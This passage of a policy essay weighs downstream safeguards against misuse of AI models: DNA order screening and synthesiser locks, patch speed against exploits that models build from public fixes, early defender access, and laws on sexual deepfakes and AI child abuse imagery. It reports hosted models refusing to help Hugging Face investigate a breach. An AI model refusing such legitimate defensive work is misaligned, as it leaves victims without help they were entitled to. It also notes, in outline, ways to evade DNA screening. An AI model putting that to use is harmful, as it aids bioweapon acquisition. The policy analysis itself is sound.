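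If Congress required screening for all synthetic DNA sold in the United States, foreign suppliers would also have to comply to sell there. Mehta and Hopkins put the American share of worldwide purchases at 30–40%, and they think such a requirement could reduce the risk from about half of global orders. China is the largest market without a national policy, though major suppliers there, including BGI, have joined the consortium.

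Tests have found serious gaps among companies that do screen. In an experiment described in 2024 by Kevin Esvelt of MIT and two colleagues, 36 of 38 suppliers shipped them fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. In October 2025, researchers led by Microsoft reported in *Science* that AI design tools could rewrite known toxins in ways that screening software often missed. They helped to fix the flaw before publishing, as they should, and the updated software caught about 97% of the variants most likely to work. Researchers will have to repeat this exercise as design tools improve.

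Each supplier also sees only its own orders. Esvelt warns that a buyer could split a purchase among several companies (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*). In *Closing the implementation gap*, Peresson and Stadler (2026) suggest looking for suspicious patterns in who orders what and when, which would require suppliers to share some customer information.

A laboratory can avoid suppliers by using a benchtop synthesiser, a machine that makes DNA on site. Under the American policy, new machines must refuse any job that a verified screening service has not authorised, apart from limited offline use. Nobody has managed a comparable control for graphics cards. Such a control is more practical for synthesisers because they do only one thing and their software can read each sequence before making it. The policy does not cover machines already in use. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out in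 王's article that it encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy back old machines but does not require them to.

Peresson and Stadler cite a RAND Europe analysis that puts the benefit of mandatory screening in the EU at €4.6 billion a year, or about €6 in avoided losses for every euro spent. Voluntary measures would bring €193 million. Such figures depend heavily on how often someone would otherwise cause an outbreak with synthetic DNA, and there is almost no evidence about that. Even so, screening is cheap compared with a pandemic, and it is one of the few measures that can stop a home user before anyone gets hurt. It probably works best against people who need a model's help in the first place, because they are the least able to obtain a pathogen by other means. Gronvall notes that an expert has many ways to alter DNA without ordering it from scratch.

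### How fast software fixes have to reach users

In computer security, the further step is an attack on someone else's machine, and it is best to prevent it by fixing flaws in the software. But attackers can also learn from a published fix where the flaw was, and exploit that flaw on machines that have not yet been updated.

Firefox is open-source, so its developers often add a fix to the public code before they ship a browser that contains it. Using a fix to build an exploit, a program that takes advantage of the flaw, used to require rare expertise. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox fixes, and the model built eight working exploits by itself in a total of about twelve hours. The first exploit was ready within an hour of the fix becoming public, 18 days before the corrected browser shipped, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows AI needs hours not weeks to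 build exploits*.

Few people can use Mythos Preview, but anyone can download GLM-5.3. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had produced working Firefox exploits for about $1,000 each, using fixes that were public but had not yet shipped. A criminal could recover that amount from a single victim. However, Firefox confines web pages to a sandbox, so an attacker would normally need a second flaw to take over the whole computer.

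Suppose a developer makes a fix public but takes 18 days to ship it to users, and a user installs it three days later. An attacker who needs one day to build an exploit then has 20 days to use it against that user. Slowing the attacker to three days, for instance by making the model harder to retrain, would cut this to 18 days, while shipping the fix on the day it becomes public would cut it to two. If attackers can build exploits in hours, updates that take weeks are too slow to protect users, regardless of any safeguards on the model.

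Developers can keep security fixes out of the public code until the new version is ready. This removes the gap between publishing a fix and shipping it, but users still take time to install the update. Microsoft does not publish the source code of Windows, yet Mythos Preview produced eight complete attacks from 21 fixes to the Windows core. Automatic installation would help most home users. Businesses have good reason to install updates more slowly, because a bad update can do as much damage as an attack. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Hospitals and factories also run equipment that rarely gets updates, and keeping it off the internet may be safest.

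Faster updates work without enforcement because nobody has to identify the attacker. The police are a much weaker second line of defence. Victims often notice a break-in eventually, but an attacker who runs the model at home leaves no record with an AI company, and many attackers live in countries that will not extradite them.

### Whether defenders should get new abilities first

Project Glasswing is Anthropic's early-access programme for Mythos Preview. Mozilla used the model to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*. This is the main evidence for letting defenders use new models first so they can prepare during the capability lag.

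Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* explains why this could favour defenders permanently. An attacker needs only one flaw and can spend months of expert labour looking for it, while a defender has to find them all. If a model makes every flaw easy to find, the defender can work through them all, and the attacker gains less from a long search. Mozilla adds that an elite human researcher could have found every flaw the model found. The argument is persuasive for Firefox, which has a large security team, but much less so for a small program whose only maintainer has lost interest, because somebody still has to check and ship the repair after a model finds the flaw.

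The scheme also depends on keeping everyone else out, but The Next Web reports that on the day Anthropic announced Glasswing, unauthorised users got into Mythos Preview by guessing its web address at an outside supplier.

A more basic criticism is that an AI company decides who counts as a defender. Hugging Face had a good claim to be one in July 2026, but the hosted models it tried first refused to help investigate the break-in it had suffered. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how its staff instead used GLM-5.2 to analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions, finishing in hours what would usually take days. Because the model ran on the company's own machines, the attacker's data and the stolen credentials in it were not sent to anyone else.

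Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, calling for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere". His company's business depends on open models, but its experience still complicates the case for restricting them. A hosted model that recognised approved investigators would have solved the refusal problem, but the company would still have had to send its secrets to an outside provider. Hugging Face says the case is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advises having a capable local model tested and ready before an incident.

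The other difficulty is that defenders may have too little time to ship fixes before a model's weights are public. Z.ai also gave selected security partners early access to GLM-5.3 (Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026)), but it published the weights two weeks later, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The Firefox fix in Anthropic's experiment took more than two weeks to ship. Z.ai has since published GLM-5.3 Flash, which has 320 billion parameters and needs 160 GB for its weights at 4 bits, so two desktops with 128 GB of memory each could hold it. The blogger jyn, in *a year to fix security*, argues that Glasswing and OpenAI's similar programme, Daybreak, are therefore running out of time, and that finding flaws is now easier than getting fixes onto people's machines.

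Early access is still useful in computer security, where a few months is enough time to patch a browser, but in biology, developing and distributing a vaccine takes longer.

### Sexual images made without consent or of children

Offenders favour image generators that work offline, but the law can still apply when someone makes, possesses or shares an image, or supplies the tool.

Sharing is the easiest act to police because a victim or a platform can see it. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of a person without their consent, including realistic fakes. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and other civil-liberties groups objected that people could use these requests to suppress lawful material. The main weakness for victims is that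 someone has to find an image before anyone can request its removal, and by then others may have saved it.

The federal act does not cover making a fake image of an adult and keeping it. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 covers this, as well as asking someone else to make one. A 2024 EU directive requires member states to criminalise such fakes by June 2027, but only when the maker publishes them and serious harm is likely. The British offence gives victims more protection in law, but in practice the police will mostly learn that an image exists because its maker showed it to somebody.

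British law has long banned making or possessing indecent images of children that look like photographs, whether or not the children are real. In 2002 the US Supreme Court struck down a ban on computer-generated images that involved no real child, so American prosecutors now often rely on obscenity law.

A case in Wisconsin shows how much this matters for models that run at home. In May 2024 federal prosecutors charged a man with using Stable Diffusion to make thousands of sexual images of children. They say he sent some of them to a 15-year-old boy on Instagram. Instagram reported the account, and the police searched his home and found evidence on his laptop. In February 2025 a judge let the charges of producing and distributing the images go ahead but dismissed the possession charge, because the Supreme Court had ruled in 1969 that people may keep obscene material in their homes. The government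 appealed. If the ruling stands, this law may not cover possessing such images of imaginary children at home, although producing them could still be a crime.

Distribution also exposed the main suspect in Operation Cumberland, a Danish man who sold access to AI-generated abuse images he had made. Europol announced in February 2025 that police in 19 countries had identified 273 suspects and arrested 25 people. Police traced his customers through payment records and user accounts. Platforms usually detect abuse images by comparing their hashes with a list of known ones. Newly generated images are not on any list, so police depend more than before on reports, undercover work and offenders' mistakes.

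The offence in the British bill of February 2025 covers the tools themselves, so the police can bring a charge when they seize a computer with a specialised generator but no finished images. It can also deter people from publishing such generators openly, but it does little to help the police find the computers that hold them.

### Harms with no later step

The table applies the three tests of enforcement to these measures.

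| Measure | Can anyone detect a breach? | Can they trace it? | Can they stop or punish it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening of DNA orders | Often, if the supplier screens | Yes, to a verified customer | Yes, before delivery |
| Locks on DNA synthesisers | On new machines | Usually, to the buyer | The machine refuses the job |
| Faster software updates | Not needed | Not needed | They block attacks on the flaws they fix |
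| Laws against hacking | Usually after the damage | Sometimes | If the attacker is within reach |
| Duty to remove sexual images | Once someone finds and reports them | To an account | Only that copy |
| Bans on making or possessing images or tools | Rarely, unless the person shares something | Yes, once police have the device | Yes, where the law covers private use |

With some harms, nobody else has a chance to step in. A person planning an attack with a knife or a car buys nothing that a shop would report. Someone in distress whose local model encourages self-harm may be the only person who sees the conversation. Propaganda is visible to everyone, but most of it is legal, and a reader usually cannot tell whether a model wrote it or which one.

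Fraud victims often notice only after the money has gone, but the bank handling the payment can delay it. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to hold a suspicious payment for up to 72 extra hours, which gives them time to contact the customer.

The worst case for these measures is a pathogen made without ordering any screened DNA. The first sign might be patients with an unfamiliar illness, weeks after the release and far away. By then, neither safeguards on the model nor screening by the supplier can help. Gronvall calls screening one tool among many and wants more money for vaccine research and hospital preparation, which would be just as useful in a natural outbreak.
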